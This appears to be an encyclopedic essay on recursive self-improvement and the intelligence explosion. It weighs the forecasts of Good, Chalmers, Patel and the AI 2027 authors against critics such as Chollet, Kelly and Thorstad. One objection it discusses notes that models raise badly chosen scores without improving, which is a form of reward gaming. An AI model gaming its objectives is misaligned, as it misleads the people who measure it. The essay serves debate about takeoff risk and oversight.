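# Recursive self-improvement of AI: whether it is likely soon, and whether the debate about it is worth having

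## What recursive self-improvement means and what is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but for most of its history nobody could build the machines it concerned. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, began to give those models parts of their own programming and research. The process is called an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement comes faster than the last and AI ends up far above human ability. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing research about as well as people to doing it far better. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts many years.

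Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this will happen, and when. Some of the disagreement is factual, and some arises because people now use "recursive self-improvement" to describe several quite different situations.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism by 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version everyone cites came six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines that came after them. His argument runs as follows:

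1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself, and its successor could do the same again.
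5. Machine intelligence would therefore climb far beyond the human level, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good left the fourth step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010) and recast the whole argument as a chain of three premises: human-level AI will come; AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after; and soon after that, AI will exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Chalmers granted this for the sake of argument and noted that a critic might not.

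Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. Good had expected his machine by 2000, but Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Accepting the argument therefore doesn't by itself give a reader reason to expect anything in a particular decade.

A larger gap in the argument is that a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or may need a long time to do it. Chalmers described one extreme, in which each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so the infinite series would fit inside four years, though Chalmers agreed that physical limits would interrupt it. If the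 gain in intelligence instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine still designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Good's premises are compatible with both series. The explosion follows only if we also assume that a designer's skill at designing increases in proportion to its intelligence. Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis, according to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026). Much of the modern dispute is about whether something like this thesis is true of AI research as laboratories actually do it.

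### Four things that share the name

Good's loop starts with a machine above the human level, whereas today's loop started well below it, with programs that do part of the work while people do the rest. Writers have used inconsistent terms for this partly automated loop. Cunningham found that writers coined most of the terms in the field once and never used them again. "Recursive self-improvement" is still used, but it has at least four meanings.

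The mildest form is assistance, in which AI makes human researchers faster. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives some early examples, including the use of AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks and in 2022 to find a faster way of multiplying matrices. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement in which such help compounds and AI laboratories become steadily more productive.

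With delegation, people choose the goal and AI carries out the research from beginning to end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes one such project. People picked an open problem in AI safety and wrote the rules for scoring the answer, and a team of AI agents (models that act over many steps with little supervision) designed every experiment themselves. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), written for the Foundation for American Innovation, the policy writer Dean Ball expected delegation on a large scale, with the effective workforce of each leading laboratory growing from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

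Recursive self-improvement can also mean that an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human taking part. Anthropic reserves the term for this case and says it has not reached it. Clark calls it the "maximalist" version. Even this version covers a wide range of capabilities. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in an essay that Cunningham quotes, marks the low end with "adequacy", the point at which machines could just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. The forecasters Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in the same list, set a much higher bar. They require AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for every person replaced. Two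 forecasts of "automated AI research" can differ by years solely because they use different thresholds.

The fourth meaning is a loop that sustains itself. In this sense, the phrase describes a series of AI systems and how the improvements change in size from each system to the next. The loop gain measures the loop's strength. It is the percentage by which AI improves further when a 1% improvement in AI is used for AI research. At a loop gain of 1 or more, each improvement produces another at least as large. At a loop gain of 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. Such a loop doubles the effect of whatever people contribute, which is a large effect, but it does not sustain itself.

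AI building its successor without human help is easy to confuse with a self-sustaining loop of improvement, but neither guarantees the other. AI might take over every research job, and progress could still slow because each further advance was so much harder. Or the gains might compound while people still set the direction, which Anthropic regards as the likely outcome.

Computer scientists also use "recursive self-improvement" literally, for a program that rewrites its own instructions, memory or code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review such programs using Roman Yampolskiy's older distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed method, and strong recursive self-improvement, which makes it better at improving. They find that most of these programs stop gaining after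 a few rounds and that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong form. This is fair evidence about a single program revising itself on its own, but weaker evidence about a company, where the improving system includes thousands of staff, data centres and new experimental results as well as the model.

### Four claims inside one forecast

People who predict an intelligence explosion are making at least four claims, and any of them could fail while others hold.

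1. Automation: AI will soon do most AI research.
2. Self-sustaining growth: the loop will then keep itself going.
3. Distance: it will go far before it meets a ceiling.
4. Spread: the gains will reach beyond tasks whose results are easy to check.

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts much of the automation claim but rejects the claim of self-sustaining growth. The first section of his *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is titled "AI is Helping Improve Itself", but he estimates that even with AI doing all the research, the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

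How far self-improvement would go is a separate question. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the curves in their models that shoot up to infinity. Something will stop the real process, and growth that looks explosive at first may turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve. The height at which it levels off matters, because a loop that sustained itself for two doublings would amount to a strong year for the industry, while Good had in mind one that lasted through many orders of magnitude.

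The spread claim, that gains on checkable tasks carry over to other abilities, is the one forecasts most often leave unstated. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from a training method in which software automatically checks the model's answers and training reinforces whatever produced correct ones. The writer Eryk Salvaggio argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that stronger performance on checkable tasks does not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, about half the time, software jobs that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check. But it put the chance of fully automated AI research by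 the end of 2028 a little below 30%.

The spread claim also affects the automation claim. AI research includes choosing which experiments are worth running, and no program can immediately check whether such a choice is right. Anthropic reports that its models still lag well behind people in choosing goals. Automation will come sooner if skill at checkable tasks carries over to these choices. Otherwise, even if AI wrote nearly all the code, the pace of research would still depend on people.

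Someone can consistently think that each of the four claims is likely and that the explosion is unlikely, because the explosion requires all four. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about one in four.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they use the term differently. Suppose two people read that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and that people still chose what to work on. One says that recursive self-improvement has begun, meaning that AI now contributes to making AI. The other sees no sign of it, meaning that there is no self-sustaining loop yet. They might even agree on what will happen next year. A similar disagreement appeared in print in the summer of 2026. Anthropic described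 its own use of AI and concluded that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, while Ord used the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work.

Each claim needs a date as well. "Near term" means up to about 2030, and "mid term" means within a few decades. Someone can reject all four claims for the near term but accept them all for the mid term, and so end up on either side of an argument about whether recursive self-improvement will happen. The process also has no clear start date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, accepts that it isn't a single moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, with people dropping out of the work and progress speeding up.

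### Software alone, or chips as well

In one version of the loop, only the software improves and the stock of chips stays fixed. AI systems working as researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, and these look for still better algorithms. Ord explains that models of this process usually set the amount of AI labour equal to computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency doubles the research staff without any new chips. He cautions that the staff in such a model grows in number but never in intelligence, so the model describes an explosion of labour and is perhaps a lower bound on what cleverer AI could do.

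Two wider loops involve hardware. In one, AI designs better chips, which factories must then make. In the other, AI and robots also take over production: the factories, the equipment inside them and the power stations that supply the data centres. The number of chips then grows as well as their quality.

Older writers mostly had hardware in mind. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, which Chalmers quotes, machines double their own computing speed, then double it again in half the time. The emphasis has since moved to software, largely because a laboratory can start using a better algorithm within days, while a new chip has to be manufactured. The software loop is therefore the natural route to a takeoff that lasts months. It is also more likely to stall, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips may not allow enough tests. Someone who expects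 it to stall for that reason can still expect the hardware loops to sustain themselves over decades, at the pace of construction. Anthropic itself lists chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that might set the speed.

### Two yardsticks

Most of the evidence in the dispute is measured in one of two units. The first is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and establishes how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on them and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate.

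The figure depends on the tasks. When METR revised its collection in early 2026, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the rate of progress rose, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR could measure. A single figure also hides differences between kinds of work. The Redwood forecast gives horizons of years for work that is easy to check and far shorter ones for other work.

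The second unit is the capability index, a single score for each model that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own, the AECI. Epoch uses benchmark results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that haven't been run on the same tests. An index is the field's closest measure of the single quantity that Good's argument assumed, but its scale is a convention, so a model that scores 10% higher is not 10% more intelligent, and nobody can infer from the score how much more research it would get done.

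An index also fails to measure whatever its benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, an expensive test that OpenAI built from realistic tasks across many occupations. Models matched human experts on it soon after its release, but the effect on the economy remained slight.

Neither unit measures the loop. If a company doubles its stock of chips and its next model scores higher, the score alone cannot show how much the chips, the human researchers and AI each contributed to the rise.

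## The case that it is likely within years

Several people who now expect a fast takeoff came to that view late or reluctantly. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) said he had reluctantly come to see a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human help. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, by which he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and thought AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

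The argument has five steps:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, and a computer can check the results of both.
2. In fields where a computer can check the answers and practice is cheap, AI has gone from poor to better than the best people within a few years.
3. AI will therefore soon match the best AI researchers.
4. A company can run as many copies of such a system as its chips allow, and the copies work fast and never rest.
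5. Years of progress will then fit into one, and that progress will extend to abilities far outside AI research.

### Research as code and experiments

Ball divides a laboratory's work into optimising complicated software, designing and testing experiments on how to train models, and building the interfaces people use to work with them. He argues that much of this is software engineering, at which the models are already highly competent. He also assumes that the laboratories' leaders mean it when they call automated research a near-term goal, and that their staff tell the truth about how much code AI writes.

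Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has tried using AI to improve AI on a small scale. He spent months manually adjusting his program for training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then let an AI agent work on it overnight. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had overlooked, including some that interact in ways people easily miss but a systematic search catches. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

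Some of a laboratory's work looks hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. But predictions about which jobs are safe from automation have a poor record. Designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

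Results vary even within programming. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such code can be tested, so being easy to check hasn't been enough to make a task easy for AI.

### What happened in mathematics

Patel's main evidence for the second step is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. Later that year OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each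 carry a million-dollar prize. Patel says the model took 88 hours.

Mathematics suits training with automatic checks because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. AI can even write the practice problems, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Companies also build training environments, essentially video games in which the model acts, scores points and tries again, potentially billions of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. Because the model learns from the checker or the score and doesn't have to copy people, human ability doesn't limit how good it can become.

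Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, however. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of enquiry. Patel agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. He also thinks AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians prove conjectures largely to understand something, and the idea of group theory matters far more to them than the answer to one hard puzzle. An AI company wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it will use a trick that nobody understands. Testing thousands of candidate tricks could therefore be enormously valuable in AI research, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

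The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was published in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its central device, called attention, as a way to run training in parallel and to carry information across long passages of text. If Douglas is right, tireless AI systems that know every neighbouring field should find many such combinations of existing ideas. But hindsight makes this combination look easy to find. A researcher in 2015 faced a great many combinations and needed computing power to test each one.

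It is also harder to give an AI cheap practice in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, but testing a new way of training models means training a model. An AI that needs thousands of rounds of practice to become an excellent researcher would need thousands of experiments. Experiments as small as Karpathy's are cheap enough for that, but the benefit of some ideas shows up only in a large model, and nobody can afford to train a large model thousands of times.

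### Research taste and the choice of what to measure

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who expect a fast takeoff think laboratories still need humans mainly for research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing.

Patel has himself explained why taste might be hard to train. In his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, he pointed out that a correct idea can take decades or millennia to confirm. Copernicus rightly put the sun at the centre of the solar system, but he assumed circular orbits, so his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the earth at the centre. Anyone who scored theories only on their predictions would have rejected the better one. Patel thought that such ideas survive through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can describe well enough to build into a training process.

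Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recall a similar episode from AI's own history in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They write that in 2003 deep learning did not work, and nothing else worked all that well either. Deep learning is now the method behind all of the leading models, yet an automated researcher that followed the best scores of 2003 would have had little reason to pursue it. This matters less for a forecast that ends in 2030, because laboratories now have a method that works, and several years of improvements to it may be enough.

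Cindy Wu raised a related objection on X, that somebody has to define a score worth improving before an AI can improve it. She thinks defining that score is most of the work of building general AI, because a model will find ways to raise a badly chosen score without getting better at what people wanted.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered on 24 November with several measures that he thinks capture general progress. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, the skill that pre-training, the first phase of training, develops directly. Others are how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast a model trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond their original purpose. The transformer's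 inventors wanted to improve translation, and the design now also generates images. Researchers developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on high-school mathematics and simple programming, and they also proved useful in many other fields.

This only partly answers Wu's objection. Predicting unseen text is hard to fake if the text is truly new, but it doesn't show whether a model can run a project for a month. The relativity test comes much closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it is slow and expensive because each new training method would need its own model, trained from scratch on old texts.

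Wu also complained that Patel had dismissed the problem of data by assuming that AI would automate it. Patel's answer draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. They compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to make synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to do them too. However, the study covered only public datasets and pre-training, so it doesn't show how much companies depend on private data or on experts in other fields for later phases of training.

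### Patel's arithmetic

Suppose that AI does come to match the best researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate of how much more each automated researcher would do than a human one. Today's AIs work at about 10 times human speed, he writes, and an automated researcher would also work through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so the sum is:

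10 × 168/40 = 42

Patel puts it at roughly 50. A human working week of about 34 hours would give that figure, and the difference doesn't affect his argument.

The calculation counts hours of work and treats each extra hour as equal to an hour of a human researcher's work. That may be fair for writing code or reading papers, but it overstates the gain for experiments, because a person's experiments already run overnight and a faster researcher has to wait just as long for the result. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, doing the other half 42 times as fast would finish the project a little less than twice as fast.

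The extra work could be worth less for other reasons too. Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the fortieth week's worth of ideas is likely to be weaker than the first. Automated researchers built from the same model may also have the same ideas and so repeat one another's work.

A company would run more than one automated researcher for each human one. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his Situational Awareness essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available when AI can automate research could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million humans, and soon afterwards run them at ten or more times human speed. By comparison, a leading laboratory has a few hundred human researchers and engineers. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that laboratories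 will run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than human ones shortly after AI becomes able to do the research. But running them would use chips that the laboratory also needs for experiments.

Patel's forecast requires much less than a 42-fold speed-up. In his replies, he predicts that one year of automated research will bring as much progress as the field made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, in 2020 and 2026, so he is predicting progress at about six times its usual rate. If progress rose in proportion to useful work, the prediction could come true even if six-sevenths of the automated researchers' work were worthless.

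Whether progress would rise in proportion to the work done depends on the returns to research effort, and estimates of those returns vary. The comparison also makes the forecast look more plausible than it should, because companies greatly increased their computing power between GPT-3 and GPT-6 as well as improving their methods. They couldn't add that many chips in a single year, so better methods would have to make up the difference.

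Large training runs also limit the pace. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can't shoot up to infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Patel's forecast doesn't require growth that extreme. But if each round took three months, each of the year's four rounds would have to deliver a year and a half of ordinary progress to fit six years into one. Some improvements are quicker, because a company can give an existing model further training or better tools without building a new one from scratch. The forecast is therefore easier to believe if much of the progress can come from such improvements.

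### From research skill to everything else

One of Patel's readers, Jim, uses AI at work every day and said he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He replied that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. But he thinks AI research is one of the few fields where AI can get ahead of people, and that better AI research would improve AI at everything else. He pointed out that GPT-6 still can't do his video editor's job, even though it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did.

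The AI 2027 scenario, which a group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a month-by-month account of how this might happen. Two of its authors, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, explained it to Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. It goes through three broad stages:

- **Automated coder.** Companies train agents to work on longer and longer tasks. Programming improves slightly in 2025, and both agents and programming improve in 2026, until AI does the engineering side of research.
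- **Automated researcher.** AI takes over the rest of the work, including the choice of what to try. The AI Futures Project calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher.
- **Superintelligence.** The automated researchers build AI that outperforms the top experts at all white-collar work, and then AI that far exceeds any person.

Each stage speeds up research by removing a bottleneck. An automated coder shortens the time between having an idea and testing it, but people still choose the ideas, so they set the pace. An automated researcher removes that limit too, and the pace then depends mainly on chips and on how long experiments take. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly thanks to AI, and that the scenario's authors think this put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

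Moving from the second stage to the third depends on a discovery nobody has made yet. As Transformer summarises the story, automated researchers first spend a few months generating synthetic data and training environments, then use them to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The resulting AI can learn a new field mostly from synthetic data, and needs only a little human data or real-world experience to confirm that it has learned correctly. Without such an algorithm, the automated researchers might be superb at AI research but mediocre at most other work.

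In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, Patel also expects quantity to help, predicting that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. More environments would help most with skills whose results a program can score. To build them for skills like persuading a client or managing a team, somebody would first have to work out what counts as success.

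Alexander and Kokotajlo made no great claims for the scenario's accuracy. Alexander told Patel that such forecasts typically end in total humiliation. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021 and meant to carry it through to superintelligence, but he deleted the last chapter. By then the automation loop was starting to take off, and he found what came next too uncertain to describe.

### Yudkowsky's argument

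Yudkowsky argued, long before today's language models, that a small improvement in the design of a mind can produce a very large improvement in what it can do. If he is right, an AI only as good as the best researchers could soon lead to one far better than any of them. The shrinking series that Chalmers described, in which each machine improves on the last by half as much as before, would then be a poor guide to what would happen.

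Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander wrote before he worked on AI 2027, sets out Yudkowsky's favourite example. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to what the animals could do, but language, mathematics and spaceships followed the second. Alexander illustrates the same idea with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of improvement is the same.

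Yudkowsky also argued that past rates of progress are a bad guide once the researchers themselves get faster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the minds designing the chips ran a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If a doubling takes people a year and a half and required only thinking, these minds would manage it in about 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would prevent anything that fast, but the example shows that the eighteen-month doubling time reflected how fast human engineers work, so forecasters can't assume it will still hold when the engineers are machines.

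The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could produce a sudden gain in those abilities. AI companies, he said, are always looking for useful abilities and will already have taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting humans for science either, yet brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power stations. Alexander thought Christiano made the stronger case and gave the chimpanzee example little weight as a result.

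Christiano also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. So far this has been right, since models helped with small pieces of AI research for years before anyone trusted them with whole projects. But this argument counts more against a sudden jump than against a fast takeoff. Christiano agreed that AI that develops better AI would lead to runaway growth, and he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Even the four-year doubling would be far faster than the usual one, which takes about 25 years.

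Soares and Bensinger say that critics have misread the purpose of Yudkowsky's argument. In their account, he and his colleagues at MIRI used it against people who thought that AI could never far surpass humans, and its conclusion was only that sufficiently intelligent AI would improve rapidly until it left people far behind. They treat whether the first such system would be a small program rewriting its own code as a separate question. A commenter on their post objected that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute, had intended to build exactly such a program. The commenter seems to be right about the history, and the large neural networks that companies later built look nothing like that program. But the argument doesn't depend on the institute's plan, because it would apply to any AI that can do the work of AI researchers.

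### The September 2026 white paper

In September 2026 the case gained senior supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote a white paper on the intelligence explosion with a group that included Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group cites evidence that AI is doing more of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI and already automates a sizeable share of their engineering. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, a single developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's advances take only weeks. If that meant four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as usual, about twice the rate that Patel expects.

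They also say that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. They list shortages of computing power, difficulties in automating the research, diminishing returns and slow training runs as obstacles, and don't claim to have ruled any of them out. The same obstacles apply to Patel's argument. Some of the authors can see how much research AI does inside their own companies, which gives their opinion extra weight, but those companies benefit when people believe AI is advancing quickly.

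Their proposals don't depend on a fast takeoff being likely. The proposals are mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, more government knowledge of how far AI research has been automated, and ways to slow or pause it. They argue that governments would have very little time to arrange any of this once an intelligence explosion had begun.

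## The case that it is unlikely or will be slow

Most arguments against an intelligence explosion are older than the language models that now write AI companies' code. Some critics think Good's idea of intelligence is confused. Others accept the idea but doubt that intelligence could grow so fast, that one system could pull ahead of everyone else, or that a very capable machine would quickly change much outside the laboratory. These doubts lead to different forecasts, and one of the best-known critics expected the world economy to eventually double within weeks.

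### Whether intelligence is one thing

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI.

Chollet argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a particular problem, so humans are good at being human in the same way that octopuses are good at being octopuses. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. If this ruled out general intelligence, calling a machine far more intelligent than a person would make no sense, and Good's argument would fail at its first step.

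Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next toss. In our world they tell you a lot. An old rule due to Laplace makes use of this. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next toss as:

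(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a one in six chance. The rule works for a coin with any bias, whereas a rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability works only for coins with that bias. People are more general still, because they notice when heads and tails alternate, a pattern Laplace's rule doesn't capture. We can therefore rank methods by how many real situations they handle, even if none of them works in every imaginable world. By this measure humans are more general than octopuses, since humans have walked on the Moon, which evolution did not prepare them for.

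I think the theorem fails as an objection. Chollet's other evidence was that the AI of 2017 was extremely specialised, with one system for playing Go and another for sorting images. That was true then, but a single model now writes code, proves theorems and translates.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related case in the same year. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, raised five objections to the idea of superhuman AI:

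1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and no person can.
2. Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AI won't be either, because engineers always have to trade one ability against another.
3. Only something very like living tissue could think like a human at a useful speed, and it would cost too much to build.
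4. Every physical quantity we know of is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and the limit may be close to us.
5. Thinking is only one ingredient of progress. Experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take, and even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

The first three objections barely weaken the case for recursive self-improvement. An AI company needs systems that are good at AI research, even if they lack other mental abilities and don't think like people. If one model can't be good at every part of the research, the company can train several. The fourth objection is true but doesn't establish where the limit is. Yudkowsky made the same point to Chollet when he wrote that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but no protective suit will save you from one. Kelly's fifth objection is much stronger, because AI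 research also needs experiments, which take time and computing power.

Chollet's better argument was that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact may never learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little to learn from. Very clever people today don't take over the world, so Chollet saw no reason why a very clever machine would.

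Yudkowsky answered that the differences between people are too small to tell us much. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. By the same reasoning, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that no relative of theirs could build a rocket. As for culture, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days it surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries.

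AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture if it can practise quickly. But a computer can't simulate a hospital or a sales negotiation nearly as well as Go, which it can simulate perfectly. Yudkowsky was right that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, but he didn't show that most useful skills need only a little. Today's models also differ from both men's examples because they start by absorbing an enormous amount of human culture as text. They no longer lack culture, but they may still lack experience that nobody has written down.

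Chollet also observed that self-improving systems are common. Good manufacturing robots help make better ones, and a rich investor can invest more. He thought such systems meet bottlenecks and resistance, so they grow linearly or along an S-curve. Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially for a long time. He agreed that science had recently advanced at a roughly constant pace, but blamed human institutions. He suggested that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous change.

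World output has grown exponentially, so it is wrong to claim that self-improving systems never do. However, an economy that grows by a few per cent a year isn't exploding, so the example doesn't show that AI progress would. To judge whether it would, we would need to know how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra effort AI can put into finding them.

### Thorstad's argument about growth

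The philosopher David Thorstad grants much of what Chollet and Kelly denied. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he assumes for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth in machine intelligence that is supposed to follow.

That growth would have to be extremely fast, because advocates usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

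Thorstad uses a 1960 model of world population to show the risk of extrapolating from accelerating growth. Population had been growing faster and faster, and the model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that a period of accelerating growth is weak evidence that the acceleration will last, and that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence.

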